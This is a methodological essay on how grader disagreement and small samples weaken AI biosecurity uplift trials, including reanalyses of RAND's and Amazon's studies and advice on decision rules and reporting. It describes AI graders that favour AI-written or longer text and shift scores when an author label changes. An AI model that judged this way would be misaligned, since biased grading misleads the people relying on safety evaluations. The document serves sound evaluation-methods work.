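Suppose the gaps that graders perceive have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. In the example trial with two graders, the first part of the variance is 0.60 and the second is 0.36 ÷ 2, or 0.18. The standard error rises from √0.60, or 0.77 points, to √0.78, or 0.88 points.

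Adding participants shrinks only the first part of the standard error, not the part due to graders. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the general formula for experiments with two samples, such as people and the faces they judge. The formula applies here if graders take the place of the faces. When every grader scores both arms, it has no term for graders' severity, but the standard error still includes variation in the gap each grader finds between the arms, divided only by the number of graders. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* also criticizes conventional power calculations for ignoring variation in the second sample.

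| Participants per arm | 1 grader | 2 graders | 4 graders | 8 graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Each entry is the standard error in points when every grader scores every plan. A trial with 200 people and eight graders would be more precise than one with 2,000 people and two graders. Judd and colleagues show that power can level off well below 100% as participants are added, though they write that many researchers assume enough participants will eventually give adequate power.

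Very small panels of graders severely limit statistical power, even with unlimited participants. Researchers would then know exactly how large a gap each grader sees, but they would still have to test whether graders in general see one, using a t-test on *k* numbers, one per grader. For a true difference of 1.6 points, that test has about 23% power with two graders, 66% with three, 93% with four and 99% with five.

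Researchers can avoid this test by drawing conclusions only about the graders they hired. That is legitimate, but readers usually want to know what experts in general would find. Even if the whole pool of graders saw no average difference between the arms, an ordinary t-test on two graders' averaged scores would be significant about 8% of the time with 20 people per arm, instead of the intended 5%. With 200 people per arm, it would be significant about 33% of the time, because the larger sample measures these two graders' preferences more precisely.

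A trial can use more graders without collecting more scores. Two graders who each score all 40 plans produce 80 scores, and so do eight graders who work in four pairs and score 10 plans each. Every plan still has two scores, so random error is unchanged, but the variance of graders' gaps is divided by eight instead of two. The standard error falls from 0.88 to 0.80, provided each pair receives five plans from each arm. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of design, which splits participants and targets into separate groups, when each response is a considerable burden.

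Training graders to a common standard can also reduce the variation between them, but the result then describes experts who have had that training. If all the graders were trained to reward detail, the average gap might even grow while they became more consistent.

### AI models as extra graders

AI models can score a plan for very little money, so the cost formula would seem to justify using many of them as graders. Whether they help depends on how closely their scores match those of experts, whether they apply the same standard to both arms, and how often they make the same mistakes as one another.

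In an early RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an automated grader to score descriptions of common laboratory procedures written by 11 language models. Preliminary checks suggested that the grader matched human experts, but Persaud and colleagues called for a more rigorous study of its accuracy. The top-scoring models were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

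In later studies, agreement between AI and human graders varies with the task. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) summarizes a 2025 review by Emirtekin of 49 studies of AI grading. The review reported quadratic-weighted kappas from 0.45 to 0.99 and correlations with human graders from 0.38 to 0.95. Agreement is highest when there is a known answer to check. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), an AI grader compared 400 short answers with reference answers and agreed with two people at kappas of 0.93 and 0.97. It made almost no difference which model had written the answer.

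Judging long reports is harder. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), AI graders judged whether research reports met detailed criteria. Their agreement with people was 0.72 to 0.76 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. This was at least 12 to 17 percentage points below the best human agreement. Allowing partial credit reduced the AI graders' agreement by about 20 points.

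Uplift studies grade work that people have written with an AI model's help, and the closest evidence suggests that graders of such work agree poorly. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score work by people who had used either a GPT or a Claude model. Three people also scored a sample from each of three tasks. GPT-5's scores correlated 0.30 with the average of the three people's scores, about the same as the average correlation between two of those people, and Morabito and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with humans about as well as they agreed with one another.

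That comparison favors the AI grader, because an average of three scores contains less random error than one score and should be easier to match. If any two people's scores correlate at 0.30, one person's scores should correlate at about 0.41 with the average of three others. GPT-5's correlation with the average was 0.58 on image generation, above the 0.50 expected of a person. On the two writing tasks, which are more like a written plan, its correlations were only 0.17 and 0.16, compared with an expected 0.39 and 0.32.

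GPT-5's agreement with human graders also varied with the model that had helped. The correlation was 0.18 for work produced with GPT models and 0.48 for work produced with Claude models. On a 5-point scale, GPT-5 scored the GPT-assisted work 0.33 points above the human average and the Claude-assisted work 0.15 points above it. The p-values imply that each correlation is based on about 27 pieces of work, so chance could explain the difference between the correlations. The difference between the two scoring gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). If the pattern is real, an AI grader could make one model look more helpful than another by giving its prose higher scores.

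A preference for AI-written text would do more harm to the uplift estimate, because only one arm of an uplift study has the model. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that AI graders rated AI-written feedback higher than experts did and teaching assistants' feedback lower than experts did. This is a grader-by-condition difference with a predictable direction. Using a grader from another company may not remove it, because *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for AI-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

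*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) offers some reassurance about AI grading from a field experiment with 388 employees of a retailer. GPT-4o-mini scored documents 4.9 points higher than human graders did, but this gap did not differ significantly between the arms. The ICC between AI and human scores was 0.56, compared with 0.47 between humans. However, everyone in the experiment used an AI model, so it could not reveal a bias toward AI-assisted work in GPT-4o-mini's scores.

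The same grader also gave longer documents higher scores. On one task, its scores correlated 0.65 with word count, and adjusting for word count cut the measured difference between the arms by a third. People who use AI models tend to write longer answers, so a grader that favors length could overstate uplift. On the other task, the grader gave 68% of documents the highest possible score, which left little room to detect an improvement.

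A small bias of this kind can outweigh the benefit of an extra score. Suppose researchers add an AI grader to the example trial's two human graders and weight all three equally. If the AI grader's error is as large as a human's and independent of theirs, the standard error falls from 0.77 to 0.73. If it also gives AI-assisted plans an extra point, the expected raw difference rises from 1.6 to 1.93. Any extra credit above about 0.77 points would make the estimate less accurate overall than leaving the AI grader out. With 200 people per arm, the limit would be only 0.24 points, because a larger trial reduces random error but not this bias.

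Using several AI graders helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an error whenever a model disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The errors correlated 0.39 on average, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. The corresponding figure for humans on that task was 5.79. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than its best member's 71.8%.

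More capable models do not solve this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as graders that chose the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. Ten weaker open-weight graders, whose errors correlated at only 0.21, were equivalent to 3.5. Mixing frontier and open-weight models gave the most independent information, though the three frontier models were still more accurate on one of the two datasets. Similarly, in Farach and colleagues' experiment, the ICC was 0.92 between two AI graders and 0.56 between AI and human scores.

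Running one model several times helps even less. Morabito and colleagues averaged three runs, and Farach and colleagues took the median of three. Both methods remove some variation between runs but leave the model's consistent scoring tendencies in place. Müller and colleagues recommend treating an AI grader as a single rater whose scores need the same aggregation and checking as a person's.

The case for using one AI grader alongside people is stronger. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) replaced human graders with AI models, one at a time, on 103 criteria for students' online research tasks. For most criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a person, judged by agreement within the group. But choosing the best of many combinations makes success more likely, so researchers would need to confirm the choice on new work.

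For a trial with 40 plans, replacing human graders with an AI grader saves too little to justify the risk. Having humans read every plan costs $12,000 at the invented rate, compared with $80,000 for the participants. Researchers could instead report the AI grader's result separately, alongside the human one, and check whether it favors one arm. They also need to blind the AI grader as carefully as a human one. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that AI graders changed their scores for identical text when the label named a different author.

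### Dividing the work among graders

After choosing the number of scores per plan, researchers must decide which graders score which plans. The simplest arrangement is full crossing, in which every grader scores every plan. For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students each scored all 150 items on three scales, in shuffled order. Full crossing cancels differences in grader severity and makes all the graders directly comparable, but the workload limits how many experts will take part.

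Balanced pairs of graders spread the work more widely. To check their AI grader, Farach and colleagues divided 96 documents among eight people in four pairs, so that each person read 24. In an uplift study, each pair should receive equal numbers of plans from the two arms, and the analysis should compare the arms within each pair. Differences in severity then cancel, as they do with full crossing. But if the pairs never change, researchers cannot tell whether one pair is harsher than another or received weaker plans. Rotating partners, so that each grader shares some plans with one colleague and some with another, lets researchers compare severity across the whole panel.

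In the cheapest design, one grader scores every plan and a second scores a sample of them. Researchers often use a version of this design to check AI graders. In *LabCompiler* (2026), two experts scored 30% of the responses that an AI model had graded, and their overall scores were within 1.8 percentage points of the model's. Similar overall scores are a weak check on individual scores, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

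The table compares these designs in the example trial. The standard errors include variation in graders' gaps, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the power figures do not.

| Design | Scores | Power | Standard error | 95% interval for one-grader reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, with 10 plans double-graded | 50 | 44% | 1.02 | Below 0 to about 0.85 |
| Two graders score every plan | 80 | 52% | 0.88 | 0.23 to 0.70 |
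| Four pairs score 10 plans each | 80 | 52% | 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.72 |
| Three graders score every plan | 120 | 57% | 0.81 | 0.31 to 0.67 |

Balanced pairs seem to make the best use of grading effort in a small trial. They estimate reliability almost as precisely as two graders who score everything. They also protect against differences in the gap each grader finds between the arms about as well as three graders who score everything, with a third fewer scores. Gupta and colleagues' large panels have the same advantage if each grader's plans were balanced between the arms.

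In a trial this small, double-grading a subset of the plans is not enough to measure reliability. With ten double-graded plans, researchers cannot tell useless grading from excellent grading, and even 20 would give an interval for reliability from about 0.07 to 0.77. Precision depends on the number of double-graded plans, not their share of the trial. For *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) had two people label only 480 of 1.2 million AI responses, having calculated that this was enough to tell a kappa of 0.80 from one of 0.60. With two graders and a reliability of 0.50, researchers would need about 215 double-graded plans for an interval 0.2 wide. Müller and colleagues expected an interval only 0.12 wide, at a reliability of 0.60, from 200 conversations with five raters each.

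In a trial with 40 participants, none of these designs can measure how much the gap varies from grader to grader. Even if two graders scored every plan, random error alone would make their gaps differ with a standard deviation of 0.89 points. Real variation of 0.6 points per grader would by itself produce a standard deviation of 0.85, so it would be hard to distinguish from error. Researchers can reduce the effect of this variation by using more graders, but to measure it they would have to pool scores from several trials or have a large panel regrade the plans.

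A double-graded sample should also be random and include both arms. *SteuerLLM* (2026) checked an AI grader of tax-law answers by having three experts all grade the same 20 statements, about a fifth of the sample. The selection favored statements that had earned partial credit, which is a good way to find disagreements. In an uplift study, however, reliability estimated from such a sample would describe the plans that are hardest to grade, and using it to correct the whole trial's effect could give the wrong answer.

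## What null and significant results mean when graders disagree

A trial with too few participants or too much grader error will often end in a null result, meaning the difference between the arms is not statistically significant. In a drug trial, a null usually leaves medical practice unchanged, because doctors don't adopt a treatment that failed to show a benefit. In an uplift study, a developer or government may act on a null, taking it as evidence that the model is safe to release. Noisy grading weakens that evidence because it makes a null more likely even when the model does provide uplift.

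### How a null becomes a claim of safety

Summaries of a null result can make stronger claims than the study itself, as happened with RAND's 2024 trial. Mouton, Lucas and Guest conclude that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk." RAND's abstract for the report is also careful, saying that the models did not measurably change the risk of an attack. But RAND's newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) told policymakers that existing models were not capable of helping. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a similar statement, that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack, and warns that it may overstate the results.

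A nonsignificant difference shows only that the data are compatible with an effect of zero. They may be equally compatible with a large effect, so the result cannot support a claim that the effect is zero. A null result also applies only to the models tested, which in RAND's trial dated from the summer of 2023. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that newer models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

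OpenAI raised a more basic objection to relying on significance tests. Researchers designed many modern statistical methods to prevent false positives, but a study of model risk is supposed to work as a tripwire, so OpenAI argued that false negatives could be much more harmful than false positives. Its own analysis compared five measures on five tasks in two groups of participants, which could amount to 50 tests. A Bonferroni correction, which makes false negatives more likely by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, would then require a p-value below 0.001. In the example trial, a one-sided test at that level would detect the true effect about 24% of the time with perfect grading and 8% with one grader.

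Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction because the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without it. But dropping the correction after seeing which result would benefit raises the false-alarm rate. Researchers can avoid both problems by naming one main outcome before the trial.

The right balance between false alarms and missed uplift depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the example trial uses one grader, half of all tested models give the full 1.6 points of uplift and the rest give none, and missing an uplift does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The usual test raises a false alarm for 2.5% of the models that give no uplift and misses 59% of those that do. A looser test with a 20% false alarm rate would miss only 17%, and the average harm from mistakes would fall by two thirds. But if fewer than about 4% of tested models gave any uplift,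 the usual test would do less harm on average. OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest when there is already good reason to suspect the model.

### Two decision rules

Under the most common rule, researchers raise concern only if they find a significant uplift. A stricter rule requires evidence that any uplift is too small to matter. Researchers first state the smallest uplift that would matter, then clear the model only if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is below that threshold. Medical researchers use the same logic to show that a new drug is not meaningfully worse than an old one.

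The table gives the chance that a model passes each rule in the example trial, if the smallest uplift that matters is 1.6 points.

| True uplift | Rule | Perfect grading | Three graders | One grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 points | Passes unless uplift is significant | 31% | 43% | 59% |
| 1.6 points | Passes only if the upper limit is below 1.6 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| None | Passes unless uplift is significant | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
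| None | Passes only if the upper limit is below 1.6 | 69% | 57% | 41% |

Grader error lets more harmful models pass under the first rule and holds back more harmless ones under the second. The chance of clearing a model at the limit stays at 2.5% under the second rule.

The rules also give developers different incentives. Walsh points out that companies funding their own studies will face a perceived conflict of interest. Under the first rule, a company that wants to release its model gains nothing by paying for more graders, since better grading can only make a real uplift easier to detect. Under the second, by contrast, careful grading helps it prove its case.

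The main argument against the second rule is that it requires large trials. If an uplift of 1 point mattered, a trial would need about 64 people per arm with perfect grading, or 127 with one grader, to have an 80% chance of ruling out that uplift when the model is harmless. Few uplift studies have been that large. Someone also has to choose the limit, and OpenAI found it difficult to say what size of effect would be meaningful. But under the first rule, the sample size and the quality of the grading determine the limit instead, because they determine how large an uplift the trial can detect. A reasonable compromise is to allow a third verdict, "inconclusive," for trials that neither find a significant uplift nor rule out one that matters.

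The second rule protects against noise only if researchers calculate the interval correctly and state the limit in points. An ordinary interval ignores differences between graders in the gap they perceive between conditions. If the example trial had 200 people per arm and two graders, and the perceived gap varied across graders with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, researchers using an ordinary interval would clear a model exactly at the limit about 16% of the time instead of 2.5%.

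A limit stated as a standardized effect is even worse, because grader error shrinks the observed *d*. Suppose the limit is a *d* of 0.8 and the model's true effect is exactly that. With 200 people per arm and one grader, the observed *d* would average about 0.57, and the upper confidence bound would fall below 0.8 in about 63% of trials. Noisy grading would make the model more likely to be cleared under a rule meant to encourage caution.

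### RAND's null as an interval

Mouton and colleagues report that viability was 0.22 points lower with a model (p = 0.64), but they don't give a confidence interval. Their published scores for the 12 main teams are enough to calculate one. The variance was 0.34 among the four internet-only plans and 0.99 among the eight AI-assisted plans, so

standard error = √(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) = 0.46 points

With so few plans, the 95% interval extends about 2.25 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −1.2 to +0.8 on the 9-point scale.

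At the upper end, a model would raise the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, or by about 0.9 within-arm standard deviations, slightly more than the true effect in the example trial. Under the second rule, the trial would clear the models only if an uplift of 0.8 points were too small to matter. That position is defensible, since a plan scoring 4.3 would still have multiple flaws on RAND's scale, but it rests on the quality of the plans and the p-value doesn't support it.

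Combining the two models also hides some of the uncertainty. The model RAND calls LLM A did slightly better than the internet alone, but the interval runs from about −1.8 to +2.0. Anyone deciding whether to release that model would need this wider interval.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, but their figures overstate the trial's sensitivity. They write that it could have detected a change of about 1.0 points, but a true change of that size would have been significant only about half the time. For 80% power, the true change would have had to be about 1.4 points. They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, but even then the difference would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Reaching significance would take about 16 times as many teams, and 80% power would take about 33 times as many.

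Four experts scored each plan on two dimensions, and their errors could account for some of the interval's width. If each expert's error had a standard deviation of 1.0 points, averaging four independent experts would reduce the error variance to 0.25 on each dimension. The two dimensions usually had similar scores, so the viability score is close to their simple average, and its error variance would be about (0.25 + 0.25)/4, or 0.125.

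| One expert's error (SD) | Error variance of the viability score | Share of the variance between plans | Narrowing of the interval with perfect grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 0.125 | 16% | 8% |
| 1.5 points | 0.28 | 35% | 20% |

These shares use the combined within-arm variance of 0.79. If the arms are kept separate, as in the standard error calculation, the estimated narrowing is about 13% or 29%, but those figures rely on the spread of just four internet-only plans. Doubling the number of teams with the same graders would have narrowed the interval by about 35%, so the number of teams was the main limit on RAND's precision.

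Discussion among the graders makes this conclusion less secure, because the calculation assumes four independent errors. If the errors were the same size but had a correlation of 0.5 between graders on a panel, the share of the variance between plans due to grader error would rise from 16% to 39%, or from 35% to 88%. Discussion may also have made the errors smaller, and it's impossible to tell from the published scores which effect was larger. More teams would have helped in either case.

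More teams would not have reduced the grader-by-condition difference. If the gap between the arms varied across RAND's experts with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the interval would widen slightly, to about −1.4 to +0.9.

### Amazon's rule for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues set out a more explicit rule for Amazon's trial. A model counted as giving material uplift if at least one technical or operational measure passed two tests. The improvement had to be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, and it had to equal at least 10% of the measure's range, which is 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. Both had to hold in two comparisons: plans written with the model against plans written without it, and revised plans against the same participants' original plans.

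This is a stricter version of the first rule, and grader noise affects its parts differently. Ignoring floor effects, a true gain of exactly 1 point would reach the 10% threshold in about half of all trials, regardless of grader noise. But noise makes significance harder to reach in both comparisons, and a nonsignificant result in either one is enough for a verdict of no material uplift.

The next table applies the rule to the example trial's scores. The groups are about the size of Amazon's, with 45 people who write plans with the model, 90 who write without it, and 45 who revise their plans. The calculations assume 20 tests and a correlation of 0.8 between true scores before and after revision, and they use t-tests instead of the study's rank-based tests.

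| Graders per plan | Smallest gain that passes, new plans | Smallest gain that passes, revised plans | Chance of passing both if the true gain is 1.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 1.5 points | 34% |
| 2 | 1.4 points | 1.1 points | 64% |
| Perfect grading | 1.1 points | 1.0 points | 90% |

The stated minimum of 1 point matters only for revised plans under perfect grading. In every other case, a gain must be larger than that to be statistically significant, so the threshold depends on how noisy the graders are. Gupta and colleagues do not report the number of tests or the standard deviations in the text, so readers can't work out how large a gain the study required. The chance of detecting uplift would be higher than in the table if the model improved several measures, because only one measure has to pass.

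Requiring a model to pass both comparisons reduces false alarms, and Gupta and colleagues argue that it gives more confidence that an uplift reflects better plans rather than statistical noise. But with two graders in this example, a model that truly improved both kinds of plan by 1.6 points would pass exactly one comparison about a third of the time, and the rule would treat that as no material uplift. The chemical domain had a broadly similar mixed result. Revised plans improved on operational measures, but Gupta and colleagues found no technical uplift, and the domain did not meet the rule.

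A model could also help novices write a plan from scratch without helping those who already have one. The rule would not detect this real increase in risk, even with perfect graders. The radiological domain, the only one that met the rule, comes close to this pattern. Gupta and colleagues describe significant technical uplift there for plans written with the model, but they don't mention a significant gain from revision, which the rule also requires.

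The 10% requirement is also poorly suited to rare outcomes. For biological plans, the separate reliability criterion sets the level of concern at a 4% chance of mass casualties. If a model raised the average estimate from zero to 9%, the estimate would be more than twice that level, but the gain would be too small to count as material.

After the radiological finding, Amazon changed the model's training and content filter, and the new version did not exceed the thresholds in follow-up testing. This is another null result, and how much it shows depends on the power of the retest. If the retest had a 64% chance of detecting the original uplift, as in the two-grader example, an unchanged model would have passed it 36% of the time. The first test may also have overestimated the uplift, and a second test would then tend to find less even if the changes had no effect.

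### Why significant results exaggerate

Researchers who find a significant effect with a noisy measure sometimes argue that the true effect must be even larger, since noise could only have hidden it. Andrew Gelman gives the example of the economist James Heckman, who called results from one early-childhood program a solid "lower-bound" for what another would achieve. Uplift researchers could make the same argument by calling a significant result conservative because their graders disagreed.

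In *Measurement error and the replication crisis* (2017), Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman rejected the idea that a significant result is more convincing when the measurements are noisy. Gelman explained in a 2017 interview that a significant result from a noisy study is more likely to be an overestimate, and can even have the wrong sign. Noise raises the difference a study needs for significance, so the results that reach significance are the ones that chance has pushed upward.

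In the example trial with one grader, a difference must be at least about 1.8 points to be significant, but the true difference is only 1.6. Any significant uplift is likely to be an overestimate, however carefully the researchers work. The average significant result is about 2.4 points, or 1.5 times the true value, compared with 1.9 points with perfect grading.

Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, found almost the same pattern in simulated medical trials with a medium-sized effect. On average, significant results exaggerated the true difference by a factor of 1.55 at 40% power, which is close to the example trial's power with one grader, and by a factor of 1.20 at 70% power, which is close to its power with perfect grading. At 40% power, only 18% of significant results in the right direction were within 25% of the true value,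 compared with 61% at 70% power. Results with the wrong sign were rare unless power was below 20%.

Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) disputes Loken and Gelman's claim that, in small samples, most significant estimates could be larger with measurement error than without it. According to the blog post, they reached this result by confusing measurement error with ordinary sampling error. Its simulation used 50 people, a true correlation of 0.15 and a reliability of 0.80. Over 10,000 runs, significant correlations were still weaker on average when the measure contained error.

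The example trial suggests that both sides can be right, depending on the units.

| Average significant result | True value | Perfect grading | One grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Observed *d* | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| *d* after correction for attenuation | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

When uplift is measured in points, grader error makes significant results exaggerate the effect more. Grader error also shrinks *d*, as it does a correlation, and this attenuation offsets some of the exaggeration. The average significant *d* is therefore slightly smaller with one grader than with perfect grading, though still above the true value of 0.8. A researcher who then corrected *d* for attenuation would overstate the effect by more than half, because the correction removes the shrinkage but not the exaggeration.

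The dispute doesn't support the claim that noise makes a significant result conservative. Replication Index agrees that researchers who observe a significant correlation cannot assume the true one is stronger, because selecting for significance inflates estimates when samples and effects are small.

The claim is more reasonable for a standardized effect that researchers would have reported whatever its size, because attenuation still applies and the effect was not selected for being large.

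Looking only at significant results overestimates uplift, and looking only at nulls underestimates it. Among the example trial's nonsignificant results with one grader, the average difference is about 1.0 points instead of 1.6. Jaksic and colleagues recommend that researchers report every analysis and that journals publish results regardless of significance. For uplift studies, that means judging each trial by its full interval and considering significant and nonsignificant trials together.

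### What a report of a null must contain

Readers can judge a null only if they can tell what size of uplift the trial could have missed, and whether the graders or the number of participants limited it. A report therefore needs to give:

- the raw difference with its 95% confidence interval, and each arm's mean, standard deviation and number of participants;
- the smallest uplift that would matter, in points, which the researchers chose before they saw the results;
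- the number of outcomes and comparisons they tested, with results before and after any correction;
- how many graders independently scored each plan, how the organizers divided the plans between graders, and whether the graders were blinded;
- the typical size of one grader's error in points, calculated within each arm from scores given before any discussion;
- the gap between the arms that each grader found, and whether the confidence interval allows for differences among those gaps;
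- the share of plans in each arm that received the lowest possible score;
- the version of the model, its safeguards and the date of the test.

Readers can't tell from a p-value and an agreement coefficient alone whether a study ruled out meaningful uplift. A p-value of 0.64 could come from a trial with thousands of participants that did rule it out, or from a trial with 12 teams that was too small to do so. Readers can't distinguish the two by high grader agreement, because graders can agree closely even when there are only a dozen plans to grade.

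The most useful addition would be a table of every grader's score for every plan, labeled by arm, with participants' and graders' names removed. Researchers could publish it without revealing what the plans contained. RAND released only each team's average scores, but those 12 viability scores were enough to go beyond "no significant difference" and calculate an interval that includes an uplift of 0.8 points. With the individual scores from before and after the graders' meeting, readers could also have measured the grader error, which had to be assumed in the calculation above.
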